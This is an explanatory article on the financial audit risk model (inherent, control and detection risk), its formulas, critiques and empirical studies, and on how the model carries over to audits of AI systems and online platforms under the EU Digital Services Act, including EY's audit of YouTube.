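# The audit risk model (inherent, control and detection risk) and its use in AI audits

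## What does the audit risk formula say, and how do auditors use it?

The audit risk model is a tool that financial auditors use to decide how much testing a company's accounts need. It starts from one risk, that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error, and splits it into three parts: how likely such an error is to arise (inherent risk), how likely the company's own checks are to miss it (control risk), and how likely the auditor's tests are to miss it (detection risk). The usual formula multiplies them:

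AR = IR × CR × DR

AR stands for audit risk. American accountants wrote the model into their professional standards in the early 1980s. Auditors in many countries still use its terms to plan audits, and writers on AI audits have since adopted them.

### What an audit concludes

A company's management prepares its accounts. An outside auditor then examines them and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules "in all material respects", so that investors, lenders and other users can trust them more. A clean opinion means the auditor found nothing materially wrong, but it is no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers are skilled. These principles come from ISA 200, the basic standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Australia's standards board, the AUASB, reproduces most of its text in *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025).

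Under ISA 200 the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Lighter engagements, such as reviews, provide a lower level called limited assurance. Absolute assurance is impossible, and most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, partly because accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, that remain uncertain however much the auditor tests them. Managers may also withhold records or collude to forge them, and auditors have no power of search and no special training in spotting forgeries. Auditors must also deliver their opinion while it is still useful and at a reasonable cost.

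Auditors look only for material misstatements, which are those that could reasonably be expected, alone or combined with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Whether a misstatement is material depends on its nature as well as its size relative to the company. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 47 (SAS 47), the main American text on the subject, gives the example of a small illegal payment that is material because it could lead to a large liability. The amended wording of SAS 47 appears in *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit* (AU 312), a standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for auditors of listed companies. In another example from the standard, errors totalling $100,000 would distort reported income but it would take $200,000 to distort the balance sheet, so the auditor must plan to catch the smaller amount. A figure for audit risk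 means little without this threshold, because the same accounts may be very likely to contain a tiny error but very unlikely to contain a huge one.

Each line in a company's accounts also involves several separate claims. "Receivables: $4 million" implies that the debts exist, that customers owe them to this company, and that the list is complete. ISA 315, the IAASB's standard on assessing risk, defines each such claim as an assertion, whether management states it or only implies it (reprinted in the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020)). Auditors consider each assertion separately because different errors need different tests. Asking the listed customers to confirm their debts can expose invented ones, but PCAOB's *Audit Sampling* points out that it cannot be relied on to reveal debts the company never recorded.

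### The four risks

**Audit risk** is the risk that an auditor unknowingly gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. For each assertion, SAS 47 divides this risk into inherent risk, control risk and detection risk.

**Inherent risk** is how prone an assertion is to material misstatement, assuming the company has no controls against it. It varies from item to item. For example, the standard notes that cash is easier to steal than coal. Complex calculations go wrong more often than simple ones, and estimates carry more risk than routine records. Outside events can also increase inherent risk. A new technology can make a product obsolete, which leaves the recorded value of the unsold stock too high.

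**Control risk** is the risk that the company's controls will neither prevent a material misstatement nor detect it in time. A control might be a second signature on large payments or a monthly comparison with the bank's records. Control risk never reaches zero, because people make mistakes, employees can collude, and managers can override the rules. Inherent and control risk together make up the risk of material misstatement, which is the risk that the accounts are materially wrong before the auditor tests anything.

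**Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement that exists. Part of it is sampling risk, which arises because the auditor examines only some items, and these may be unrepresentative. The other part, non-sampling risk, would remain even if the auditor examined every item, because the auditor could still choose an unsuitable test, misapply a suitable one or misread the result. According to SAS 47, good planning and supervision are enough to make non-sampling risk negligible, and the planning formula assumes they have.

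### How inherent risk entered the formula

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published an early version of the equation in an appendix to SAS 39, *Audit sampling* (1981). In a conference paper, *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (1984), the auditor Donald Leslie traced the equation to an older statement, SAP 54. The SAS 39 version multiplied the risks that internal controls, the auditor's broad comparisons and the detailed tests would each miss an error. With Leslie's illustrative figures, that gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03.

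The 1981 formula left out inherent risk. According to a footnote, inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so the model set it "conservatively at one", which treats a material error as certain to arise wherever controls are absent. Two years later, the AICPA made inherent risk a separate component in SAS 47, *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983). Auditors can still set inherent risk at the maximum if they think assessing it is not worth the effort.

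If inherent risk is included in Leslie's example at 0.25, the first three factors (0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40) multiply to 0.03, so an auditor aiming for an audit risk of 3 percent can drop the detailed tests. Leslie reported that some members of the AICPA's task force had worried that an auditor under competitive pressure could always use inherent risk to justify doing less. Leslie shared the worry but still wanted inherent risk in the model, using a different equation because the simple product is not the probability that a clean report is wrong.

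SAS 47 contains no equation. It describes the components in words, lets auditors express them as percentages or on a scale from minimum to maximum, and leaves how to combine them to professional judgement. The formula is in the appendix to the sampling standard, AU 350, with a warning that auditors should not treat it as a complete mathematical formula, because it omits some factors that may affect the individual risks. The PCAOB replaced AU 312 for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, but its current sampling standard, *AS 2315*, keeps both the formula and the warning.

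### Planning with the formula

In practice an auditor runs the formula backwards. The auditor first decides how much audit risk is acceptable. The appendix uses 5 percent as an illustration, a figure that Leslie thought had hardened into a standard. The auditor then assesses inherent and control risk and solves for the detection risk that the tests may carry:

DR = AR / (IR × CR)

Suppose the auditor sets inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent, because she expects the company's controls to stop about half of any material misstatements.

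DR = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

If a material misstatement exists, the tests must have at least an 87.5 percent chance of catching it, which means a detection risk of at most 12.5 percent. If inherent risk were 40 percent, the allowable detection risk would double to 25 percent.

Auditors need separate evidence for the control risk figure, which they get by testing whether employees actually apply the controls. In the AU 350 example, an auditor can tolerate a control failing on up to 5 percent of items and finds no failures in a sample of 60. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of a true failure rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). Two or more failures may be too many to support the same conclusion. The failure rate is not the same as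 control risk, because a payment that lacks its approval signature may still be proper.

The appendix goes one step further and splits detection risk in two:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other related tests miss the misstatement. Analytical procedures are plausibility checks on whole figures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's. TD is the risk that tests of details, which examine individual items such as invoices, lead the auditor to accept a balance that is materially wrong. With inherent risk at its maximum, control risk at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent:

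TD = 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33

A one-in-three chance of wrongly accepting the balance sounds reckless for a test on its own. Here the test is the last of several barriers. The appendix works out the allowable TD for a range of cases, all with audit risk at 5 percent and inherent risk at 100 percent:

| Control risk | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | – | 50% |
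| 30% | – | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | – | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

A dash means the other factors already bring audit risk to 5 percent or less, so the auditor may not need the planned test of details.

The sample does not have to grow as fast as the allowable risk (TD) falls. When an auditor expects to find no errors, the necessary sample size is roughly proportional to −ln(TD), which reproduces Leslie's own comparisons of sample sizes. Cutting TD from 33 percent to 5 percent makes it between six and seven times smaller but takes only about 2.7 times as many items.

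### What the auditor can and cannot change

Inherent and control risk exist in the company whether or not anyone audits it. An auditor may lower the estimate of control risk after testing controls, but the testing does not improve the controls. Detection risk is the only component the auditor can change directly, by choosing a more effective procedure, testing closer to the year end or examining more items. The planning figures stay provisional throughout the audit. If the tests turn up more errors than the auditor expected, the earlier assessments were probably too favourable, and the auditor may have to redo the plan.

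The formula sometimes implies that an auditor needs no substantive tests, meaning tests of the figures themselves. If inherent and control risk are both 20 percent, their product is 4 percent, which is below the 5 percent target, and the formula gives an allowable detection risk of 125 percent. SAS 47 bars auditors from relying completely on their assessments of inherent and control risk and skipping substantive tests where material misstatements could exist. The rule makes sense because those assessments are judgements about the company and its procedures, and without substantive tests a mistaken judgement would not be checked against the balance itself. The appendix's table is consistent with the rule, since every dash falls in a column where analytical procedures, which are themselves substantive tests, supply some of the assurance.

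The definition of audit risk excludes false alarms, in which an auditor concludes that sound accounts are materially wrong. PCAOB's text of SAS 47 explains that an auditor who reaches that conclusion would ordinarily extend the testing and ask the company to re-examine the figures, which would normally reveal the mistake. This takes extra time, but an auditor who wrongly concludes that the accounts are sound has no similar prompt to check again. The definition also excludes the auditor's own exposure to lawsuits and bad publicity, and an auditor is not allowed to test less because that exposure seems low.

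### The current international standards

ISA 200 keeps the same components but doesn't specify a formula. It defines audit risk as a function of the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, and treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. Auditors may use a mathematical model if they find one helpful. As in the formula, the greater the risk of material misstatement, the less detection risk the auditor can accept.

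The IAASB made the larger change in *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, which it issued in December 2019 for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021. The standard directs auditors to consider a set of inherent risk factors: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to management bias or fraud. Auditors use these factors to place each risk on a "spectrum of inherent risk", based on the combination of a misstatement's likelihood and possible size. Risks near the top are "significant risks" and require specific responses.

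ISCA's *Singapore Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021), the Singapore version of ISA 315, illustrates this approach with a supermarket chain. Theft of cash is likely, but the stores hold so little of it that cash would probably not count as a significant risk. For a company negotiating the sale of a division, a misstatement of goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, could be both likely and large. An unlikely misstatement can also rank high if it would be very large. This makes the formula harder to apply literally, because a position on a spectrum that combines likelihood with size is not a probability, and an auditor must convert it into one before multiplying.

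SAS 47 let auditors assess inherent and control risk together, while ISA 315 requires separate assessments. Under ISA 315, if the auditor does not plan to test whether the controls work, the risk of material misstatement equals the inherent risk, so CR is one in the formula. The allowable detection risk in the earlier example then falls from 12.5 percent to 6.25 percent, and by the same logarithmic rule the sample needs about a third more items. An auditor can weigh this extra sampling against the work of testing the controls.

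ISA 315 recognises that for some risks, substantive tests alone cannot provide enough evidence, so the auditor has to test the controls. A telephone company's revenue, for example, depends on millions of calls and downloads that leave no record an auditor could observe outside the company's own systems. Testing more billing entries cannot show whether those systems captured the activity correctly.

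The IAASB has since revised related standards. Its new fraud standard requires auditors to check, before concluding an audit, whether their assessments of fraud risk still hold (IAASB, *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to its standards on responding to assessed risks (ISA 330), audit evidence (ISA 500) and analytical procedures (ISA 520). Comments on its *Exposure Draft for the Audit Evidence and Risk Response Project Overall* (2026) close on 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final versions. ISA 200 and ISA 315 are not among the three standards that the board is revising, though the package includes consequential amendments to other standards.

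## Is the result the chance that a clean report is wrong?

The product IR × CR × DR is the probability that a material misstatement arises and that both the company's controls and the auditor miss it. This joint probability is a share of all audits, including those in which the auditor finds a misstatement and withholds the clean opinion. A lender holding a clean report can rule those audits out, so she needs the posterior risk, which is the probability that the accounts contain a material misstatement given that the audit found none. The posterior risk is never smaller than the product and can be many times larger.

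### Leslie's formula

In Leslie's example, the controls miss 30 percent of material misstatements, and the auditor's procedures miss 10 percent of those that remain (0.40 × 0.25). If inherent risk is 75 percent, misstatements arise in 7,500 of 10,000 such audits. The controls miss 2,250, and the auditor then misses 225 of those, so the joint risk is 225 in 10,000, or 2.25 percent.

In another 2,500 audits there was never a misstatement to find. If nobody has found anything, the audit must be one of these 2,500 or one of the 225 failures. The posterior risk is therefore 225 out of 2,725, or 8.3 percent. In general:

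Posterior risk = (IR × CR × DR) / (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR)

Leslie computed both figures for a range of inherent risks, keeping the other components fixed:

| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.50% | 2.91% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.26% |
| 95% | 2.85% | 36.31% |
| 100% | 3.00% | 100% |

The product and the posterior risk are nearly equal when misstatements are rare, but as misstatements become common, the posterior risk climbs steeply while the product barely changes. In the bottom row, the auditor is certain that a misstatement exists, so a search that finds nothing must have failed.

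The table also shows that leaving out inherent risk, as the 1981 formula did, is conservative only when inherent risk is about 50 percent or lower. Above that, the formula's result, 3 percent in every row, understates the posterior risk.

A study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants recommended the posterior formula. In *Audit Risk Modelling*, Woodhead (1992) called it the Canadian approach and described the multiplicative formula as the familiar one in the United States and Britain.

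### Errors that the controls correct

Leslie's calculation leaves out the 5,250 audits in which the controls caught the misstatement. It assumes that the auditor looks into what the company's control staff found, and so learns of any material error they caught. In practice the staff may simply correct an error before the auditor arrives. The accounts are then sound, and they receive a clean opinion like any others. Adding these cases gives 7,975 clean opinions, of which 225 are wrong, or 2.8 percent. The formula becomes:

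Posterior risk = (IR × CR × DR) / (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR × CR)

With inherent risk at 100 percent, this version gives 4.1 percent and Leslie's gives 100 percent. Leslie's is the right formula for an auditor who has examined the control records and seen that the controls caught nothing, while this version is right for an outside reader who does not know what the controls caught.

The danger for that reader is a high risk of material misstatement (IR × CR), rather than high inherent risk alone. If an auditor meets a 5 percent target for audit risk, the reader's posterior risk is 0.05 / (0.05 + 1 − IR × CR). In the earlier planning example, where inherent risk is 80 percent and control risk is 50 percent, the posterior risk is 7.7 percent. If the risk of material misstatement were 90 percent, it would be 33 percent, even though the auditor met the same target.

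### False alarms and borderline errors

Both formulas assume that an auditor never rejects sound accounts. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, pointed out that the posterior risk depends on the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate. An auditor who rejected 90 percent of all accounts, sound or not, would have a detection risk of only 10 percent, but her clean opinions would carry no information. In terms of odds:

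Posterior odds of misstatement = prior odds × DR / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the risk of material misstatement is 22.5 percent and the detection risk is 10 percent, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent raises the reader's posterior risk from 2.8 to 3.5 percent. The fraction on the right, which statisticians call a Bayes factor, measures how strongly a clean result counts against a misstatement. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* proposes that auditors use Bayes factors instead of the usual significance tests.

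Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt (2001), in *The impact of false rejection risk on posterior audit risk measurement*, partially defended the standard model. They concluded that with careful planning, false alarms add little and posterior risk hardly differs from planned risk. This cannot hold for every client, because the 33 percent figure above already assumes no false alarms. Their result also depends on the chance of rejection jumping sharply at the materiality threshold. Without that jump, they found, testing would leave posterior risk at the level set by inherent and control risk.

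Leslie's paper shows why the threshold matters. Suppose an error rate of 3 percent is material and the auditor examines 115 items. If the true rate is 3 percent, the sample will contain no errors about 3 percent of the time. The simple formula treats every account as either error-free or exactly at the threshold, and the sample separates those two groups well. But if half the accounts are just below the threshold and half just above it, an error-free sample is almost equally likely from either group, and the posterior risk stays at about 50 percent.

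Leslie then tried a more realistic spread, in which error rates ranged from zero to 5.4 percent and clustered around the threshold. As in the 8.3 percent example, three-quarters of the accounts were materially wrong, but the posterior risk rose to 24.6 percent. The effect was much smaller in a favourable case, where only a quarter of accounts were materially wrong and most errors were well below the threshold. The posterior risk in that case was 1.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent from the simple formula.

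### Are the components independent?

Multiplying the three risks is exact if each is estimated conditional on the ones before it. Control risk must be the chance that the company's controls miss the misstatements that actually arise there, and detection risk must be the chance that the auditor misses those that got past the controls. The formula goes wrong when an auditor estimates each risk separately and multiplies them as though they were independent.

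If two checks each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 4 percent of errors escape both. But suppose 10 percent of errors are invisible to both checks, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete customer list. Out of 1,000 errors, 100 escape for that reason. Each check misses another 100 of the remaining 900, and if those misses are independent, about 11 errors escape both. Together the checks miss about 111 errors, or 11 percent, nearly three times the independent figure. Testing either check alone would still show a miss rate of 20 percent.

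The accounting researchers Cushing and Loebbecke raised the problem of dependence between inherent and control risk in a 1983 critique of the model. In one of their examples, which Buckless (1989) recounts in *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, employees are more tempted to commit fraud when controls are weak because they are less likely to get caught, so weak controls raise inherent risk as well as control risk. Cushing and Loebbecke suggested defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the controls.

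Leslie replied that auditors could assess preventive controls together with inherent risk, and use control risk only for controls that detect errors afterwards. Leslie also denied that weak controls always mean high inherent risk. A manufacturer of two-ton concrete supports can leave its yard unfenced with little risk of theft, while securities left on a bank's office tables would soon disappear.

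Dependence can also run in the other direction. In Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler describe two companies with identical controls, one inherently riskier than the other. They argue that the auditor should assign the riskier company a higher control risk, because when more material misstatements arise, the same controls are more likely to let one through. They found that auditors did base later assessments on earlier ones, as the model requires.

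Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases that differed in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The assessments of inherent and control risk were positively correlated, which Messier and Austen took as a sign that auditors recognise the dependence and allow for it. The correlation does not show that auditors allow for it by the right amount. It could also arise if auditors with a bad impression of a client rated both risks higher.

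### Unsuitable tests and deliberate concealment

The planning formula also treats non-sampling risk as negligible. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the auditor's test is unsuitable for the misstatement in question, and that a suitable test would miss it 5 percent of the time through sampling. Detection risk is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. Examining every item would reduce it only to 10 percent. An auditor who reported only the sampling figure would understate detection risk by almost two-thirds.

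The assumption is less likely to hold for fraud, because someone concealing a misstatement can choose a place that neither the controls nor the audit covers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud stays hidden by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients, and the collapse gave new auditors, journalists and investors strong reasons to examine those companies closely.

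Dyck and colleagues looked at misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and evidence from before the collapse supports this. If so, a lower rate of exposed fraud at the other companies reflects weaker detection. They estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 percent interval of 24 to 45 percent. For frauds exposed by auditors, the figure was 29 percent. Both figures are upper bounds, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. Most of the cases are alleged frauds that companies settled without a court ruling on intent.

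The implied miss rate of at least two-thirds covers whole companies and all kinds of detectors, so it differs from the DR in the formula, which concerns one assertion in one audit. Still, it is far above the 12.5 percent detection risk in the earlier planning example, and suggests that a figure based on honest mistakes is a poor guide to deliberate concealment. Dyck and colleagues also estimated that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If two-thirds of those frauds stay hidden, about 7 percent of the companies with no detected fraud are committing fraud.

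### The defence of the model as a planning aid

Defenders of the formula answer that it was never meant to measure the reliability of a finished audit. Buckless writes that Cushing and Loebbecke, despite their criticisms, considered it useful for planning, as did Kinney, another critic writing in 1983. These critics rejected using it to evaluate results. In any case, the inputs are judgements, and if an auditor underestimates each of the three risks by a fifth, the true product is almost double the calculated one.

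Leslie disagreed, arguing that the models for planning and evaluating an audit should be consistent. To reach a 3 percent risk when inherent risk is 75 percent, the product formula lets the detailed tests miss a third of material misstatements. Leslie's posterior formula lets them miss only 8.6 percent, which requires a sample more than twice as large. If the controls correct errors without the auditor's knowledge, the posterior formula requires a sample only about a fifth larger than the product formula does. The planning defence is therefore reasonable for ordinary clients with working controls. It is weakest where a misstatement is likely from the start, because the product formula then leads to too little testing.

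Leslie also observed that auditors commonly started with a small sample and enlarged it only if they found errors. An auditor who expects a material misstatement should instead keep searching when the first sample looks clean.

### Ignorance and probability

One problem with inherent risk is that the same number can mean two different things. An auditor may set it at 100 percent because she is sure that something is wrong, or because she has not looked and wants to be cautious. Leslie's formula treats both as certainty that something is wrong.

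Belief functions, from a mathematical framework called Dempster–Shafer theory, distinguish a lack of evidence for an assertion from evidence against it. Srivastava and Mock, in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, divide the weight of each piece of evidence into support for an assertion, support against it, and a remainder that supports neither. Suppose the evidence supports a receivables balance to a degree of 0.6 and nothing counts against it. The remaining 0.4 is unassigned. The belief that the balance is wrong is then zero, but the plausibility that it is wrong, meaning the extent to which the evidence does not rule out an error, is 0.4. Under ordinary probability, a 0.6 probability that the balance is right would mean a 0.4 probability that it is wrong.

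If a second, independent piece of evidence supports the balance to a degree of 0.5, the plausibility of an error falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The audit risk formula uses the same multiplication, and Srivastava and Mock cite earlier work by Srivastava and Shafer that interprets its result as a plausibility. On that reading, an inherent risk of one means only that the auditor has no evidence yet. Srivastava and Mock extend the method to evidence both for and against the balance, which auditors often meet once testing begins. A lender still cannot tell from a low plausibility how often clean reports are wrong.

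### Do auditors follow the formula?

Buckless tested this at Michigan State University with 61 audit managers. Each manager rated the audit risk of eight cases on a nine-point scale. The cases combined high and low levels of three factors: the expectation of errors (inherent and control risk together), the risk that analytical procedures would miss an error, and the risk that tests of details would miss one. Thirty managers judged the whole receivables account, and the other 31 judged only whether its valuation was correct.

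If the managers had multiplied the components, weaker tests of details would have raised their ratings much more when the other two risks were high. In the group judging the whole account, weaker tests raised the average rating by 0.94 points when the other two risks were low and by 1.16 points when both were high. The pattern was similar in the valuation group. Buckless found no statistically significant evidence that either group was multiplying the components and concluded that the managers were adding them.

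Buckless also divided the managers' ratings by nine to turn them into percentages. Their direct ratings of audit risk averaged 50 and 51 percent in the two groups, but multiplying their component ratings gave only 17 and 18 percent. Buckless inferred that auditors do more work than the formula requires. That inference is weak because a rating of five out of nine need not mean a 56 percent probability. The additive pattern has a similar weakness, because multiplying the risks would look like adding the ratings if each step on a manager's scale multiplied the risk by the same factor.

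The earlier experiments that Buckless reviews gave mixed results. Two studies found no multiplication of the risks when auditors judged whole accounts. Two others found patterns consistent with multiplication, one in how far auditors would rely on controls over accounts payable and the other in the audit hours they planned.

Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, examined the files on revenue work from 78 audits conducted from 1996 to 1999 by one office of a Big 4 accounting firm, mostly for technology clients. The auditors had rated inherent and control risk as low, medium or high, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.75. They tended to gather more persuasive evidence, such as confirmations from outside the company, when they rated inherent risk higher, and to do more testing when they rated control risk higher.

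The two ratings explained these choices better when kept separate than when multiplied into one score. The auditors responded to risk, as the model intends, but they responded differently to each kind, which a single score hides. All 78 audits ended in clean opinions with no known failure afterwards, so the files cannot be used to check whether the auditors' risk ratings were accurate.

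## What do the three risks mean when an AI system is audited?

An auditor of an AI system checks claims, or assertions, about safety or legal compliance rather than money. A developer might claim that its chatbot does not help with cyberattacks, or that every model passes a safety review before release. The equivalent of a material misstatement is a failure serious enough to make the claim false for someone relying on it, such as a bank deciding whether to buy the system.

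| Term | Financial audit | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Customers owe us $4 million" | "Our chatbot does not help with cyberattacks" |
| Material misstatement | Much of the debt does not exist | Users can get real help with attacks |
| Inherent risk | The chance of such an error if the company had no controls | The chance of such a failure if the chatbot had no safeguards |
| Control risk | The chance that the company's controls miss the error | The chance that filters, monitors and release checks miss the failure |
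| Detection risk | The chance that the auditor's tests miss the error | The chance that the outside auditor's tests miss the failure |
| Audit risk | The risk of a clean opinion on accounts that are wrong | The risk of a clean opinion on a claim that is false |

An AI auditor can sometimes switch off the controls, which a financial auditor can rarely do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI developers. They want auditors to test versions of a model without its guardrails, to learn how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed. If a chatbot helps with 40 of 100 test attacks when its filter is off and with 4 when it is on, the filter has missed a tenth of the attacks it needed to stop.

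Control risk is the chance that the safeguards leave the claim false, which is different from the share of attacks they miss. If one successful attack is enough to falsify the claim, a filter that stops 90 percent of attacks still leaves it false.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as a control. Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. An auditor can treat that training as a control and estimate inherent risk from a version of the model without it, or treat it as part of the model and count only the filters and monitors as controls. Either works, as long as the auditor doesn't count the training twice by lowering both inherent and control risk because of it.

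### Audit risk and residual risk

Audit risk is the risk of a wrong opinion, whereas residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after safeguards, whether or not anyone audits them. Suppose 40 of 100 AI products have a serious flaw in their safeguards. An auditor finds 36 of the flaws and gives clean opinions on the other four faulty products, so audit risk is 4 percent. Audit risk stays at 4 percent whatever the developers do next, but four faulty products reach the public if they repair everything the auditor found, and 40 do if they release the products unrepaired.

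Better testing reduces harm only if someone acts on the results, for example by fixing the fault, delaying the release or refusing to buy the system. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

A large residual risk can also remain when a clean opinion is correct. If a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 95 percent of harmful requests, and the claim is true, the auditor is right to approve it. But up to 50,000 out of a million harmful requests may still get through.

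### Where the translation strains

AI auditors have no agreed threshold of materiality. A financial auditor can start from a share of profit or assets, but there is no comparable benchmark for a failure rate. One set of working instructions for a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of wrong recipes. Accountants already accept that a small illegal payment can be material because of its nature, and most of the important claims in an AI audit may have to be judged the same way. Detection risk has no definite value until the auditor has decided which failures are material.

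An auditor of a chatbot also has no list of everything that users might type into it, whereas an auditor of receivables can sample from a ledger of debts. Logs of past conversations are a partial substitute, but they leave out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Even the list of systems may be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer runs many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the best-known version could be accurate and still miss the most dangerous one. Financial auditors face the same problem with debts that a company never recorded. One remedy in the proposal is to account for the developer's computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained computing hours.

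The third strain is that AI systems change after the audit. A company's accounts for last year do not change, but a developer can alter a chatbot's behaviour overnight by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool, without touching the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Some auditors test more often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the AI company AIUC that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

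### The European rules for online platforms

The clearest legal borrowing of the model is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). It sets the rules for the yearly audits that very large online platforms and search engines must undergo under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The audits cover algorithms that recommend videos, target advertisements or remove posts, and can extend to chat features built on large language models. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, or explain why they could not. The Regulation defines the four risks as follows:

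- **Audit risk** is the risk that the auditor issues an incorrect opinion or reaches an incorrect conclusion about compliance.
- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service's nature, design, activity, use and context, or from the nature of the obligation.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the provider's internal controls do not prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time.
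- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor does not detect a misstatement that matters for judging compliance.

These definitions differ from the accounting ones in two ways. They count a false alarm as an incorrect opinion, which the accounting definition does not. They also define a "misstatement" as an error or omission in what the provider tells the auditor, or in the test environment it supplies, rather than a failure of the service itself. For example, a platform would make a misstatement if it gave its auditor a safer version of an algorithm than the one its users get. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the audit reports of nineteen platforms and search engines, notes a related concern, that critics often question whether the data platforms publish about themselves are complete.

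The second difference means that the three risks, as defined, should not be multiplied together. Inherent risk concerns breaking a rule, while control and detection risk concern inaccurate information, and a platform may break a rule and report it honestly. The Regulation itself contains no formula, and an auditor who wants to use the one from the audit risk model must first restate all three risks so that they refer to the same failure.

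The regulation requires the auditor to analyse the three risks for each obligation before testing begins, update the analysis as evidence comes in, and include it in the audit report. The analysis must consider the social and economic setting of the service and any earlier audits of it or of similar platforms. Under the recitals, auditors of applications built on language models should assess the provider's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

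The auditor must choose samples without interference from the provider, aim to minimise detection risk, and justify the sample size and sampling method. Because platforms personalise what people see, the recitals suggest sampling from the different groups of users that personalisation creates. For example, a sample of adult accounts might reveal nothing about what the same algorithm shows to children.

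### What one auditor did

In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined YouTube's compliance from August 2023 to May 2024. EY assessed the three risks for each obligation, then decided whether to rely on YouTube's controls, test compliance directly, or do both.

For YouTube's duty to provide a point of contact, EY treated as material an error rate above 5 percent or a control that worked for less than 95 percent of the period. Other serious departures could also count. These thresholds may suit routine duties, but they would be far too loose for a claim that a single failure could disprove.

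When EY relied on controls and had more than one source of evidence, it checked as few as 25 items from populations above 250. When it had only one control to test, or relied on direct tests alone, it used larger samples, such as 60, or added other procedures. If 5 percent of items were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 would contain none 4.6 percent of the time. The smaller sample is therefore weak on its own, but adding a second, independent test of the same strength lowers the chance of missing the problem to about 8 percent. When EY found one error that looked random, it tested at least 15 more items, but it treated a systematic error as non-compliance without further sampling.

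EY concluded that YouTube had complied with its legal obligations in all material respects, with certain exceptions. It examined only some of YouTube's algorithms, and only as far as it needed to test compliance. EY aimed for reasonable assurance on the obligations it tested, but its opinion gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", so a parent could not use it as evidence that YouTube's recommendations are safe for children.

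YouTube also supplied many of the benchmarks for its own audit. For example, it defined a "single point of contact" as one way to contact the service for help. EY could reject a benchmark as inadequate, but its professional standards barred it from writing a replacement. An auditor in that position may have a very low detection risk for a claim that promises very little. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues try to bring the discipline of financial audits to algorithms through criteria fixed before the audit begins. They derive such criteria from New York City's law on bias in hiring algorithms.

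Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that the share of positive opinions in the DSA audits rose from 72 percent in the first year to 79 percent in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. The platforms may have improved, but the same figures could result from auditors missing more problems, so the share of positive opinions cannot be used to measure detection risk.

### Levels of assurance

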